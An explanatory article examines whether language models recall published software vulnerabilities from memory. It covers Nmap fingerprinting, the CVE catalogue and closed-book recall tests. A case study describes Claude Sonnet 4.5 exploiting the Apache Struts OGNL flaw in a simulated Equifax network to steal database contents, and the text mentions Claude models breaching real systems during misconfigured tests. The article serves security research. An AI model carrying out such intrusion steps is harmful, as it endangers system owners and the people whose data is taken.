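# Do language models recall known software vulnerabilities from memory, and does it speed up attacks?

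## From a service fingerprint to a known vulnerability

The public text that language models learn from includes many security advisories, write-ups of past breaches and attack code that researchers post. A model trained on it may be able to look at the signs of what software a server is running, name a published flaw in that software and write a working attack, without searching the web or a database. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. It is harder to say how much this ability helps an attacker, because people could turn a version number into a list of flaws, and often into a ready-made attack, long before language models existed.

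### From a port to a version number

A server offers its services on numbered ports, by convention port 80 for web pages, 25 for mail and 22 for remote logins. But anyone can run a web server on some other port, so an attacker (or a hired tester) who finds an open port next wants to know which program is answering there, and which version. The service fingerprint is the set of signs that identify the program and version, such as a greeting line or "banner", a default page, or a characteristic pattern of replies.

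Nmap, a free and very widely used port scanner, automates service fingerprinting. According to *Technique Described*, a page of its manual, Nmap first connects and waits for about five seconds. Many mail, file-transfer and remote-login servers send a banner unasked, and Nmap compares whatever it receives with about 3,000 stored signatures. If that fails, it can send probes written for particular services and compare the replies. In a sample run in Nmap's *Service and Application Version Detection*, it scans 100 ports on one machine in just under 15 seconds and identifies OpenSSH 4.3, the mail server Postfix (no version) and Apache 2.2.3 on CentOS Linux. The manual uses "service fingerprint" more narrowly, to mean the data Nmap prints when it gets a reply it can't match.

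Fingerprints can mislead. An administrator can alter a banner to hide what is really running, as NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* pointed out in 2008. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also runs the vulnerability database discussed below.)

### The catalogue of known flaws

Once an attacker knows a service's product and version, they need a flaw in it. The public catalogue of flaws is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in which each entry has an identifier such as CVE-2021-44228. Under the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each identifier refers to one vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Authorised organisations assign the identifiers, each within its own field. CVE-2021-44228 is "Log4Shell",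 a flaw in the logging library Log4j that lets an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, is the authority responsible for that entry.

A bare CVE record may contain little more than a description, the affected product and some links. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores, a classification of the type of weakness, and product names in a standard form that a program can match. These names follow the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which NIST's *Official Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) Dictionary* (2022) describes as a structured naming scheme for systems, software and packages. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) gives the example of a vulnerable release of Log4j whose CPE name begins `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1`, where "a" stands for application and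 the vendor, product and version follow. The same library is stored on disk as log4j-core-2.14.1.jar and has another name in Maven, the package system for Java, so a person or program has to recognise that all three names refer to the same library.

Nmap reports the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) name of what it finds when it can, according to Nmap's *Service and Version Detection*. The National Vulnerability Database lists flaws by CPE name, so a database query can match the two without any understanding of the software.

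The catalogue is large and growing fast. In *SoK*, a November preprint that surveys what language models can do in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 304,028 records published from 2018 to the end of October 2026, not including those from earlier years. In April, Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) put the whole catalogue at roughly 330,000 records in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, but the number of new records per month nearly quadrupled during the year, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

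NIST (2026) announced in April that it would stop trying to enrich every record, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. It had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still had a backlog going back to early 2024, most of which it moved to a category called "Not Scheduled". The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST will still prioritize flaws that meet certain criteria, such as being on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. For the rest, a tool that relies only on NIST's product names will miss some matches. Other sources, such as vendors' own advisories and GitHub's advisory database, fill part of the gap. For some flaws from 2024 and 2025, a recent model might still have learned a product-to-flaw link that the NVD lacks, though there is reason to doubt that models remember such minor entries.

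Everything in the catalogue is by definition public, so it contains no zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. Once a flaw becomes public, TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* calls it an n-day, or one-day. Usually a patch for an n-day exists, and the flaw stays open only on machines whose owners have not installed it. Models can recall only n-days, because they cannot remember a flaw that nobody has written about. They have also found zero-days by analysing code, and Lbath and colleagues date the first such finds by agents to 2024.

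### What scanners and exploit archives already do

Vulnerability scanners go a step further than Nmap. They identify the operating system and main applications on a machine and match them against a database of known flaws, or send test inputs and compare the responses with the signatures of known flaws. In 2008, NIST described this as routine but noted that scanners report many vulnerabilities that don't exist, miss others, and recognise only those included in their latest update. It advised having someone with expertise in networks and operating systems interpret the output.

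A beginner with a browser can match service banners to known vulnerabilities in minutes, which is more or less the task that looks so striking when a language model does it unaided. In a lab exercise from Embry-Riddle's *Scanning and Enumeration*, a chapter of a university textbook, students connect to open ports, copy down the banners and find at least one CVE for each, with the NVD as a suggested place to look. The sample answers pair the file server ProFTPD 1.3.5 with CVE-2015-3306, OpenSSH 6.6.1p1 with CVE-2016-6515 and Apache 2.4.7 with CVE-2022-22720. One port sends no banner, and the answer there is "Not enough information".

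An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability to make software do something it should not allow, such as running an attacker's commands. A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger the flaw, but it may not do anything more. For example, crashing a program can prove that a memory error is real without giving anyone control of the machine. Researchers and attackers have published both kinds of code for years. Exploit-DB is a searchable archive of them, Metasploit is a framework in which the user picks a tested exploit and enters the target's address, and GitHub hosts many separate proof-of-concept repositories. Lbath and colleagues used all three to measure how soon public exploit code appears after a CVE record. The median delay was one to two days from 2020 to 2025 and five days in 2026. These medians cover only flaws for which someone published code. For those flaws, an attacker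 willing to wait a week can often download code that a model would otherwise have to write.

The baseline for measuring the uplift from recall (the gain in speed, success or reach over the next best means) has to be an attacker who has Nmap, a scanner, a search engine and Metasploit. No real attacker starts with nothing, so a comparison with someone who does would greatly overstate the gain.

### Four steps

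Separating the steps from fingerprint to break-in is useful, since a model can be good at one and poor at another, and experiments rarely test all of them.

1. Recognise the product, and if possible its version, from the fingerprint.
2. Name a published vulnerability in it.
3. Judge whether this particular installation is affected.
4. Produce an exploit that works against it.

In an invented example, a tester finds a login page on port 8443 and shows it to a model. The model identifies the page as Larkfile, a document server, and reads the version in the footer as 6.2. It recalls that Larkfile's preview function has a published flaw that lets an outsider run commands. It also recalls the correct CVE number and the correct range of affected versions, from 6.0 up to the fix in 6.2.3. It therefore reports the server as vulnerable. But the footer shows only the first two parts of the version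 number, and the server is running 6.2.5, which has the fix. The model has passed steps one and two but failed step three, even though everything it recalled was correct. The exploit it then writes will not work, and the tester may lose an hour finding out why.

If the same model is tested on a server that does run 6.2.1, step three now comes out right, but step four can still fail. The model has the right general attack but sends its input to a web address that belongs to a similar flaw in another product, and the server returns an error. The model may or may not use that error to correct itself on the second or third try.

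A later step can also succeed when an earlier one partly fails. If the model remembered the flaw perfectly but got one digit of the CVE number wrong, looking up that number would lead to an unrelated record. The exploit would still work, because the attack doesn't use the number. A quiz on CVE numbers therefore tests part of step two and is weak evidence of whether the model could break in.

General knowledge falls short soonest at step three. Advisories mostly give affected versions as ranges, and Mandl and colleagues point out that tools disagree even on how to read a range, for instance on whether it includes a pre-release version. A distributor may also have added the fix to an old release without obviously changing its version number. And a product may contain a vulnerable library but be configured so that it never reaches the faulty code. Mandl and Mandl explain that the supplier can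 then issue a formal statement that the product is not affected. A banner shows none of this. Attackers can crudely get around the problem by launching the exploit to see if it works. This leaves traces in the logs and sometimes crashes the service, but someone trying thousands of servers at once may not mind.

### Remembered facts and looked-up facts

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. The weights don't contain a table with a row for each CVE. A model can link Log4Shell to CVE-2021-44228 because thousands of documents mention the two together. If a flaw appeared in only three obscure advisories, the model may barely retain it or may mix it up with a similar one, and its answer will be worded just as confidently. The model also can't identify the document a remembered fact came from, so a user has no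 quick way to check it.

With lookup, a search tool, a database query or a person puts the text of the record into the model's input, so the model reads it rather than recalling it. The text can be only hours old, and it comes with a source. The search can still return the wrong record, or the model can misread the right one, but someone can trace these errors.

Recall is hard to separate from lookup in an experiment. Kali Linux, a version of Linux that many testers use, comes with an offline copy of Exploit-DB that can be searched with a single command, so an agent can look up exploits even with the internet switched off. To show that a model used recall, an experimenter has to remove local archives as well as network access, or confirm from the logs that the model consulted neither.

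A model's knowledge of vulnerabilities is also limited by its training cutoff, the date after which events are absent, or nearly absent, from its training data. Commentary on a flaw builds up over months, so the training data may contain only the first short notice of a flaw disclosed a few weeks before the cutoff. That notice may also be out of date, as Mandl and Mandl describe how version ranges and assessments change after publication when people investigate further. A model may therefore recall a flaw quite accurately as it was understood at the time, including a list of affected versions that its maintainers have since corrected.

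A model's training cutoff handicaps an attacker less than the number of new vulnerabilities suggests. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records published from January to October 2026, close to three in ten of all those since 2018. A model whose training data ended in December 2025 would have almost none of them in its weights. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and old flaws stay open for a long time on machines that nobody updates. Lbath and colleagues cite a figure from the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Known exploited vulnerabilities are also the ones people write about most, so they are the ones a model is most likely to remember well.

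## A recorded case: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Equifax simulation

In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of how two of its models attacked a simulated copy of Equifax's network, with excerpts from the transcripts. The newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found a web server, identified CVE-2017-5638 as the way in, wrote a working exploit and copied data from the databases behind the server. Anthropic says the model looked nothing up, which is probably true, though the excerpts leave out how it worked out what software the server was running. The exploit looks more like something it remembered than something it devised.

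### The breach and the copy

CVE-2017-5638 is a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building websites in Java. Struts uses an expression language called OGNL internally. In the vulnerable versions, an outsider can put an OGNL expression in a web request header, and the server will evaluate it and run any command it contains, without requiring a login.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) summarises the breach from a 2018 report by congressional staff. The attackers used this flaw to get into two of Equifax's public web servers two months after it was disclosed. They found login credentials in plain text on one of the servers and used them to get into database servers on another part of the network. They took consumer data from 48 databases.

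The researchers, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, rebuilt the Equifax breach as one of 40 test networks. The copy has two web servers running a vulnerable version of Struts and, on a second network, 48 database servers. The databases hold fake email addresses, social security numbers and home addresses. One of the web servers, picked at random, has a plain-text configuration file for SSH (the standard program for remote logins) with access details for all 48 databases. The other web server doesn't lead to the databases. The real file may also have contained other credentials, which the copy leaves out.

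Nobody defends the simulated network. Singer and colleagues mention that Equifax was not actively monitoring its own rules for detecting stolen data, so the simulation is closer to the real breach than it may seem. A company that did monitor such rules would be harder to attack than the simulated network or Equifax was.

### Three set-ups

Anthropic compares three runs. In the first, the older model Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only a command line on a Kali Linux machine. It looked up its own network address, listed the running programs, searched the disk for files with "password" in their names and tried to print some captured data, but got no output. It then described its surroundings as a "highly restricted environment" and ended the session. It never scanned the neighbouring network, which contained the web servers.

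In the second run, Sonnet 3.5 had the Incalmo toolkit, the main subject of the paper by Singer and colleagues. With Incalmo, the model chooses among five kinds of task (scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges there, copy data out), and conventional programs carry them out, so the model doesn't type commands itself. The program for moving to another machine looks up an exploit that matches the target's flaw, either in Incalmo's own library or in Metasploit, so the model doesn't need to know about Struts or any CVE. With this help, Sonnet 3.5 broke into the web servers, found the credentials and took the files from all 48 databases.

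In the third run, Sonnet 4.5 had no toolkit, only the shell on Kali, and it also succeeded. Anthropic concludes that the newer model has both technical knowledge and problem-solving ability that the older one lacked. Anthropic says Sonnet 3.5 could not write the exploit and "lacked this capability entirely".

The comparison doesn't support that last claim. Sonnet 3.5 failed at planning. It didn't scan the right network and stopped before finding a single target, so the run never tested whether it knew about CVE-2017-5638 or could exploit it. It might have named the flaw if someone had shown it the web server.

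Two further experiments by Singer and colleagues also suggest that a lack of exploit knowledge wasn't the main thing holding older models back. In one, Sonnet 3.5 replaced Incalmo's movement program and typed its own commands, while conventional programs still did the scanning and everything else. It captured at least some of the target data or important machines on all three networks tested, including the Equifax copy. The scanning program may well have supplied the name of the flaw, so this is weak evidence about recall, but Sonnet 3.5 evidently had some way to get from a flaw to a break-in. In the other experiment, ten models could choose from 19 ready-made low-level actions, including a working Struts exploit, but didn't have the five broader tasks. None of them captured anything on any of ten networks, though the restriction to a menu may have been part of the problem.

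The improvement between the two models in Anthropic's comparison looks more gradual when Sonnet 4, which came between them, is included. Using a plain shell and a prompt that the researchers wrote with an expert's help, Sonnet 4 took data from one of the databases on the Equifax copy. The only way in was through the web servers, so it must have got past at least one of them. In one case it also wrote an elaborate Struts exploit that didn't work. Sonnet 4 could therefore recall the flaw and roughly how to attack it, but it didn't reliably get the details right.

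### From the scan to the data

The published lines from Sonnet 4.5's run can be compared with the four steps of recognising the product, naming a flaw, judging whether it applies and producing an exploit.

The model first scanned every port on one of the web servers with Nmap, which took about two minutes. The line that Anthropic quotes shows that the scan found Apache Tomcat 9.0.83 on port 8080. The model then wrote, "This is a Struts2 Showcase application", referring to a demonstration site that comes with Struts.

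For the second step, it noted that Struts 2 had had several critical vulnerabilities and named CVE-2017-5638 as the one to use.

The third step is almost absent. The published lines don't give the version of Struts, and in none of them does the model consider whether someone had patched the server. The model called the flaw its entry point and launched the exploit to see what happened. That was a good strategy on this network because the server was vulnerable and nobody was watching the logs.

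In the fourth step, the model wrote a web request whose header contained an OGNL expression. The expression bypassed Java's restrictions on such code and ran a harmless command that prints the name of the current user. The reply was "tomcat", the account that runs the web server, which confirmed that the model could run commands on the machine.

It used the same exploit to read the SSH configuration file, which listed the databases and their addresses. The attacker's machine could not reach the databases directly, so it had the web server log in to the first one and print the contents of a data file.

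It is unclear how much data Sonnet 4.5 took. The comparison lists "2+ database files" for Sonnet 4.5 and 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with the toolkit. But in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a different passage, in which Anthropic says Sonnet 4.5 can take all of the simulated personal information. The two statements are compatible if "2+" counts only the files in the quoted part of one run. Once the model had the configuration file, it only had to repeat the same steps to take the remaining databases. However, it was rerunning the exploit to send each command, which Singer and colleagues single out as a fragile way to control captured machines, whereas professional attackers install a program that waits for their commands.

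### What the model recognised

The model can't have learned from Nmap's line that the server used Struts. Tomcat runs Java web applications of all kinds, most of which don't use Struts, and its version number doesn't identify the libraries inside them. Anthropic attributes the recognition to "service fingerprints", but these must have included more than the scan line.

The model most likely fetched the web page. It sent its exploit to an address containing the word "showcase", which it had either seen or guessed. If it had fetched the page, the title or text probably named the application, so the model could identify the product with little or no recall. It would then have needed recall only to get from Struts to a particular CVE, and from there to an exploit.

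The demonstration site also makes the simulation easier than a real attack, because company websites rarely reveal which framework they use. Anthropic's list of caveats doesn't cover this difference. An attacker facing an ordinary login page on Tomcat would have to infer Struts from subtler signs, such as URL endings or the wording of error messages, or would just try the exploit on every Java site they could find.

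Sonnet 4.5 may also have been given a hint that the target was a copy of Equifax's network. Nearly every technical account of the breach names CVE-2017-5638, so a model that recognized the target would hardly need to look at the server. The machine names in the published lines, such as "webserver-0" and "database0", don't point to Equifax. Singer and colleagues describe the prompt as giving the goal and some details of the environment, such as a request to steal data from a network with a certain range of addresses. In a June 2025 post about the toolkit, Anthropic described the prompts as introducing Incalmo, the scenario and the goal, which leaves open whether they mentioned Equifax. Anthropic's comparison doesn't reproduce the prompt for Sonnet 4.5, and publishing it would settle the question.

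The model's training data may also have included a description of the test. Singer and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2025, months before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. They warn that AI companies may end up including the test networks in training data once the networks are public, and say they plan to keep some tests unpublished in future. A model that had learned a description of the Equifax copy could recall the Struts servers and the file of credentials. Nothing in the published lines suggests this happened, and the model seems to discover things as it goes, but it would be hard to rule out from a transcript.

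### What "without lookup" rests on

Anthropic writes that Sonnet 4.5 identified the CVE "without external prompting or database lookups". The passage Schneier quotes makes the slightly stronger claim that the model wrote its exploit "without needing to look it up or iterate on it".

These claims are about what the model did, and they don't depend on whether it could look things up, which it could. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes the set-up for these tests as a shell on a Kali Linux machine. Kali's offline copy of Exploit-DB would probably have given the model a ready exploit for a flaw this well known, and Anthropic doesn't mention removing the archive.

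The claim of recall depends on the full log, which should contain every command the model ran. Anthropic's researchers can check that log, but outside readers have only a few lines from it, some of them shortened. Anthropic probably would not have made the claim if the log contained a search of the archive, and the model's output ("Struts2 has had several critical vulnerabilities") reads like a list from memory. The evidence for recall is reasonably good, but it comes from one company's report on its own model.

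Internet access is less of a concern here, and the log is better evidence of that than the network's intended isolation, since a network that is supposed to be sealed may not be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during other security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. One evaluation partner had built all of those tests, and Anthropic doesn't connect the problem with the Equifax copy.

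### Remembered or worked out

Anthropic writes in its account of the attack that the model "constructed" the exploit "from scratch", but in the summary on the same page it writes that the model's success involved "reproduction of a preexisting exploit".

Both can be true if "from scratch" only means that the model typed the exploit out itself instead of downloading it. The second description is more informative, though. Researchers published working exploits for this flaw in 2017, and people have since copied them into many articles and code repositories. A model could reproduce one from memory, much as it can a famous poem.

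Sonnet 4 was probably recalling published code, with mistakes, when it wrote the failed exploit that Singer and colleagues print. The exploit checks whether the server is running Windows and, if so, runs commands in a different way. The web servers in the simulation run Linux, so someone writing an attack on this particular server would have little reason to handle Windows, whereas someone publishing an exploit for general use would want it to cover both. The visible part of Sonnet 4.5's exploit begins very similarly, but Anthropic has cut the middle out, so the two can't be compared in full.

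Anthropic takes the working exploit as a sign of "integrated knowledge" of how the vulnerability works, beyond knowing that it exists. That may be right, but this test can't show it, because the model could have got the same result by reproducing a public exploit from memory without understanding it. To distinguish understanding from recall, one could change the server so that the published exploit fails but a small, sensible modification succeeds.

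The difference matters a lot for predicting how a model will handle a flaw that has a public advisory but no finished public exploit, because the model then has to work out the attack from the description instead of recalling it. It doesn't matter to an attacker targeting an unpatched Struts server.

### Two trials out of five

Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax copy in two of five trials. With so few trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 5% to about 85%, so the result is consistent with a model that nearly always fails or one that usually succeeds.

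The figure also covers the whole attack, from the first scan to the stolen data, and the comparison doesn't show where the other three trials failed. The model might have named the CVE and written a working exploit in all five trials, then failed to find the credentials in three (one of the two web servers is a dead end). Or it might have misremembered the exploit three times. Its recall would be much more reliable in the first case than in the second. Other researchers have found that agents can name the right CVE much more often than they exploit it.

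If the log contains no lookup, this one successful transcript is enough to show that a general-purpose model can get from a running server to a working attack without a vulnerability database. It doesn't show how often models can do this, or how far the ability extends beyond Struts.

The other test networks provide little evidence about whether Sonnet 4.5 can recall flaws in products other than Struts. In its system card, Anthropic charts results for four simulated attacks and adds that no model captured anything on five more networks. Sonnet 4.5 did as well as or better than earlier models on almost every measure, and made progress on the "Dumbbell" networks, where all the earlier models had failed. But the 15 web servers on a Dumbbell network also run a vulnerable version of Struts, so progress there is further evidence only about Struts.

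Singer and colleagues built a network of 25 machines with a variety of flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely. A model working from memory would have to recall several different exploits, so we would learn more about recall from a transcript from that network, with the local archives removed, than from another one from the Equifax copy. Anthropic's step-by-step comparison covers only Equifax.

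In the system card, Anthropic interprets the five failures as a gap in the ability to carry out a mostly autonomous attack from beginning to end. The evidence supports this explanation better than a limit on the model's memory. Knowing the right CVE gets an attacker into one of these networks, but most of the work comes after that. In logs of earlier models working with a plain shell on two of the networks, Singer and colleagues found that between 47% and 90% of the tasks the models attempted were irrelevant to the attack, such as guessing passwords or attacking services with no flaw in them. A further 6% to 41% were relevant but badly executed, including incorrect exploits. Long outputs from earlier commands also filled up the models' context and may have made it harder for them to keep to a plan.

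Sonnet 4.5 is now several generations old, so the failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a later Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to do so and given access. AISI used its own simulated networks, so the results aren't directly comparable with the Equifax ones. AISI also found that Mythos Preview could discover vulnerabilities by itself. This makes recall harder to detect in newer models, because a break-in through an old flaw doesn't by itself show whether the model remembered the flaw or found it afresh.

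## Closed-book tests of what models know about CVEs

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got into the Equifax copy through one of the most written-about flaws of the past decade, so its success is weak evidence of how well it remembers the other 300,000 or so entries in the CVE catalogue. Closed-book tests, in which researchers question a model without giving it documents, search or tools, measure recall more directly. Few such tests cover CVEs. The models tested, mostly from 2024, did badly, but none of the tests covers the kind of recall that an attacker needs most.

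### Three directions of recall

A model could recall a CVE in at least three ways. It could describe the flaw when given the identifier, supply the identifier when given a description, or name a flaw, and perhaps its identifier, when given a product and version.

A model that has learned from sentences of the form "A is B" may answer correctly when asked about A, but it often can't produce A when asked about B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this "reversal curse" among the causes that earlier researchers have proposed for false answers.

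An attacker who has a service fingerprint such as "ProFTPD 1.3.5" needs the third direction, from product to flaw. The tests described below don't cover it, and their results don't transfer directly. This direction may be easier than the other two, because an old release of a popular server can have dozens of published flaws and the attacker needs only one that works. But the model also has to remember which versions each flaw affects, which a quiz on identifiers may not test.

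The missing test would not be hard to build. The university lab exercise that has students find a CVE for each banner is a small version of it. Researchers could give a model a few hundred banners, including some from fully patched releases to catch invented answers, and score the flaw, the version range and the identifier separately.

### A hundred real identifiers and a hundred invented ones

In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025), Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues tested the other two directions on ChatGPT between April and June 2024. They picked 100 CVEs at random from GitHub's advisory database, generated another 100 identifiers in the correct format, and checked that none of the generated ones was in the National Vulnerability Database. They typed each identifier into ChatGPT and asked for a title, the affected product and version, the severity, the type of weakness,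 the publication date and a description.

One evaluator judged 96 of the answers about real CVEs and 97 of the answers about invented ones to be believable. The evaluator then compared the answers about real CVEs with the original advisories. Ninety-five were "totally different", which meant entirely unrelated, three had some connection to the original, and two had a significant connection but differed in the details. The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether each invented identifier was real or fake, and it didn't identify any as fake.

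The prompt probably made the first result worse. It told ChatGPT to fill in every label and return no other text, so ChatGPT couldn't say "I don't know" without breaking the instructions.

The sample also affects the result, because a random draw from the catalogue consists mostly of flaws that hardly anyone has written about. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a flaw in the build server Jenkins that lets a logged-in user with several accounts cause login failures by editing the "full name" field. Attackers exploit only a small share of CVEs, and those get far more coverage than this one. The 95% failure rate is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often ChatGPT failed to recall a typical CVE in 2024, but it probably overstates how often it would have failed on the flaws that attackers use.

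The researchers also gave ChatGPT the 100 real advisories and asked for the identifiers. It got 94 right, though it had almost never produced the right description from an identifier. A description offers more clues than a string of digits, but a gap this large is hard to believe. CVE records usually print the identifier before the description, so the reversal curse would favour recalling descriptions from identifiers, which is where ChatGPT failed.

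ChatGPT most likely copied the CVE identifiers from the advisories it was given. The Jenkins advisory printed in the paper has its identifier on the first line, and Abdullah and colleagues don't mention removing that line before pasting the advisories in. The six errors are slightly odd, though, because copying should have given a score even closer to 100. The paper also doesn't rule out that ChatGPT was searching the web, but if it had been searching throughout, it should have given at least a loose description of far more than five of the real flaws.

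The researchers also gave ChatGPT its own descriptions of the 100 real CVEs and asked for the identifiers again. The template for those descriptions had no line for the identifier, and ChatGPT returned the original identifier only once. This result fits the copying explanation but doesn't prove it, because most of the descriptions were made up and had no correct identifier. The 94% figure shouldn't count as evidence of recall until someone repeats the test with the identifiers removed.

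### An identifier that exists and the right identifier

The six wrong answers may include real identifiers that belong to other flaws. Abdullah and colleagues call all six "fake" in their abstract, but they marked an answer as false whenever it wasn't completely correct.

A real identifier attached to the wrong flaw is harder to catch than an invented one, because looking it up brings up an official record instead of nothing, and a hurried reader may take that record as confirmation. When the researchers gave ChatGPT its own descriptions of the 100 invented CVEs and asked for their identifiers, ten of the identifiers it returned were in the database, though all ten were wrong because the flaws didn't exist. A script that only checked whether an identifier existed would have accepted them, so someone has to compare the product in the record with the product on the server.

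Web search doesn't always fix this. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT's search tool was given a nonexistent CVE identifier, it often found pages about CVEs with the same final digits but a different year. The retrieved text can then mislead the model.

A wrong CVE identifier mainly hurts an attacker who uses it to search Metasploit or Exploit-DB, since they may download the wrong exploit and waste some time.

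Models make fewer mistakes of this kind when the prompt contains the right identifiers. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models write rules for Snort, a program that monitors network traffic for signs of attack. They gave each model a description of a network and a list of the CVEs on its machines. They counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address from outside the network, or if its description cited a CVE or proof of concept that was neither on the list nor logically linked to it.

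Only 2.81% of the rules failed this check. The failure rate rose to 12.91% when the researchers also supplied proof-of-concept code, which lengthened the average prompt from about 7,500 tokens (word fragments) to more than 58,000.

Most of the errors were stray IP addresses, and the researchers didn't check whether the stray CVEs existed, so neither number is a rate of invented CVEs. But the 2.81% is an upper limit on how often a model cited an unrelated CVE when it had a list and no exploit code. Di Filippo and colleagues suspect that the stray addresses came from memory, because the models had probably seen published Snort rules in training and reused parts of them.

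### True or false, with and without the record

Despite its name, the "Knowledge test on Common Vulnerabilities" (KCV) tests reading rather than memory, because the prompt includes the CVE record. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a benchmark of whether models can advise on the security of industrial control systems. The model marks 466 statements about CVEs published in 2024 as true or false, for example that exploiting a particular flaw requires a user to do something.

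A companion test, VOOD, uses the same statements without the record. All seven models tested had training cutoffs before the CVEs came out, so the right response was always some form of "I don't know". The score is the percentage of questions on which the model gave that response.

| Model | KCV: correct with the record (%) | VOOD: admitted not knowing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
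| Gemini-Pro | 83.5 | 86.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.6 | 69.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 82.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 85.2 | 27.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 78.3 | 8.4 |

ChatGPT-3.5 read CVE records fairly well when given them, but without them it failed to admit ignorance on more than nine in ten questions about flaws it could not have known. In most of their errors on VOOD, the test without the records, the models wrongly accepted a statement as true. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the models were making things up, or perhaps attaching details of older CVEs to the new ones. Larger models were not reliably better, and Llama3-70B did much worse than the smaller Llama3 model.

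ChatGPT-4's score shows that at least one model available in 2024 could usually recognise an unfamiliar CVE when given an explicit option to say so. Abdullah and colleagues found that ChatGPT never flagged an invented identifier, but they don't specify which version they used. If it was 3.5, their finding is about what you would expect from the VOOD result.

Scores on KCV have hardly changed since. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) report 88.9% for OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini, 86.2% for the open model Qwen3-235B and 89.4% for the best of the models they trained for security work. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and didn't test any of the largest frontier models.

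The lack of progress makes sense if most models can already read a short record and the remaining questions depend on fine distinctions. In one question from 2024, the record described the database library PyMySQL as failing to escape JSON keys properly, but the statement to be judged had "values" instead of "keys". All seven models marked the statement true, even though they had been given the record. The same kind of mistake could make a model misjudge whether a particular server is vulnerable, but it isn't a failure of memory.

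Researchers could now use VOOD to test recall. The 2024 CVEs in VOOD are no longer new to a model whose training data runs through 2025, so researchers could give credit for correct answers instead of for "don't know". They would have to allow for guessing, since a model that marks everything true would get some right by luck. Ovadia and colleagues ran three of the six SECURE tests, but not VOOD.

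A good test would also compare flaws by age and by fame. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* uses a suitable sample of 500 severe CVEs, 50 from each year from 2016 to 2025. However, its metric estimates how much a model draws on the text it is given and how much on its training, not whether the model remembers a flaw correctly.

No published closed-book test of 2026 frontier models appears to break down results by disclosure year or by how well known the flaws are. The ChatGPT and VOOD results come from models more than two years old. Newer models very likely recall more, but nobody seems to have measured how obscure a flaw can be before they fail to recall it.

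### Why models remember famous flaws and invent obscure ones

The main reason is that far more documents give Log4Shell's number than that of a minor Jenkins flaw. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that earlier research found models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. The benchmark's own questions are about concepts that don't exist, and models respond to them much as they do to questions about rare real ones. This matches the ChatGPT study, in which answers about real and invented CVEs were almost equally believable and nearly all answers about real ones were wrong.

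The second reason is that the number is arbitrary. A model that only vaguely remembers a flaw in a web framework can sensibly guess that the flaw lets outsiders run commands through a malformed request. But nothing about Apache Struts suggests the digits 5638, so a model that hasn't memorized them will almost certainly guess wrong.

Kalai and colleagues analyze mathematically how often a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training to behave as an assistant, gets arbitrary facts wrong. They show that its error rate should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. In their example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

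Here is an invented example with CVEs. Suppose the training data contains 10,000 sentences that each pair a flaw with its CVE number:

- 50 famous flaws with 120 sentences each (6,000 sentences)
- 500 fairly well-known flaws with four sentences each (2,000 sentences)
- 2,000 obscure flaws with one sentence each (2,000 sentences)

Of the 10,000 sentences, 2,000 (20%) are about a flaw that no other sentence mentions. If one sentence were removed at random, there would be a 20% chance that its flaw appeared nowhere in the remaining data. So a new sentence from the same source would have roughly a 20% chance of being about a flaw the model had never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics.

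A well-trained base model gives each kind of text about the probability with which it occurs, so it has to reserve about 20% of its probability for pairings of flaws and CVE numbers that weren't in its training data. But it can't distinguish the true unseen pairings from the false ones. A year's CVEs can run to tens of thousands of numbers (Lbath and colleagues counted nearly 90,000 records in the first ten months of 2026), and only one is right for a given flaw. Almost all of the reserved 20% therefore goes to false pairings, so about one in five of the pairings the model produces will be wrong, even if it has memorized every training sentence perfectly.

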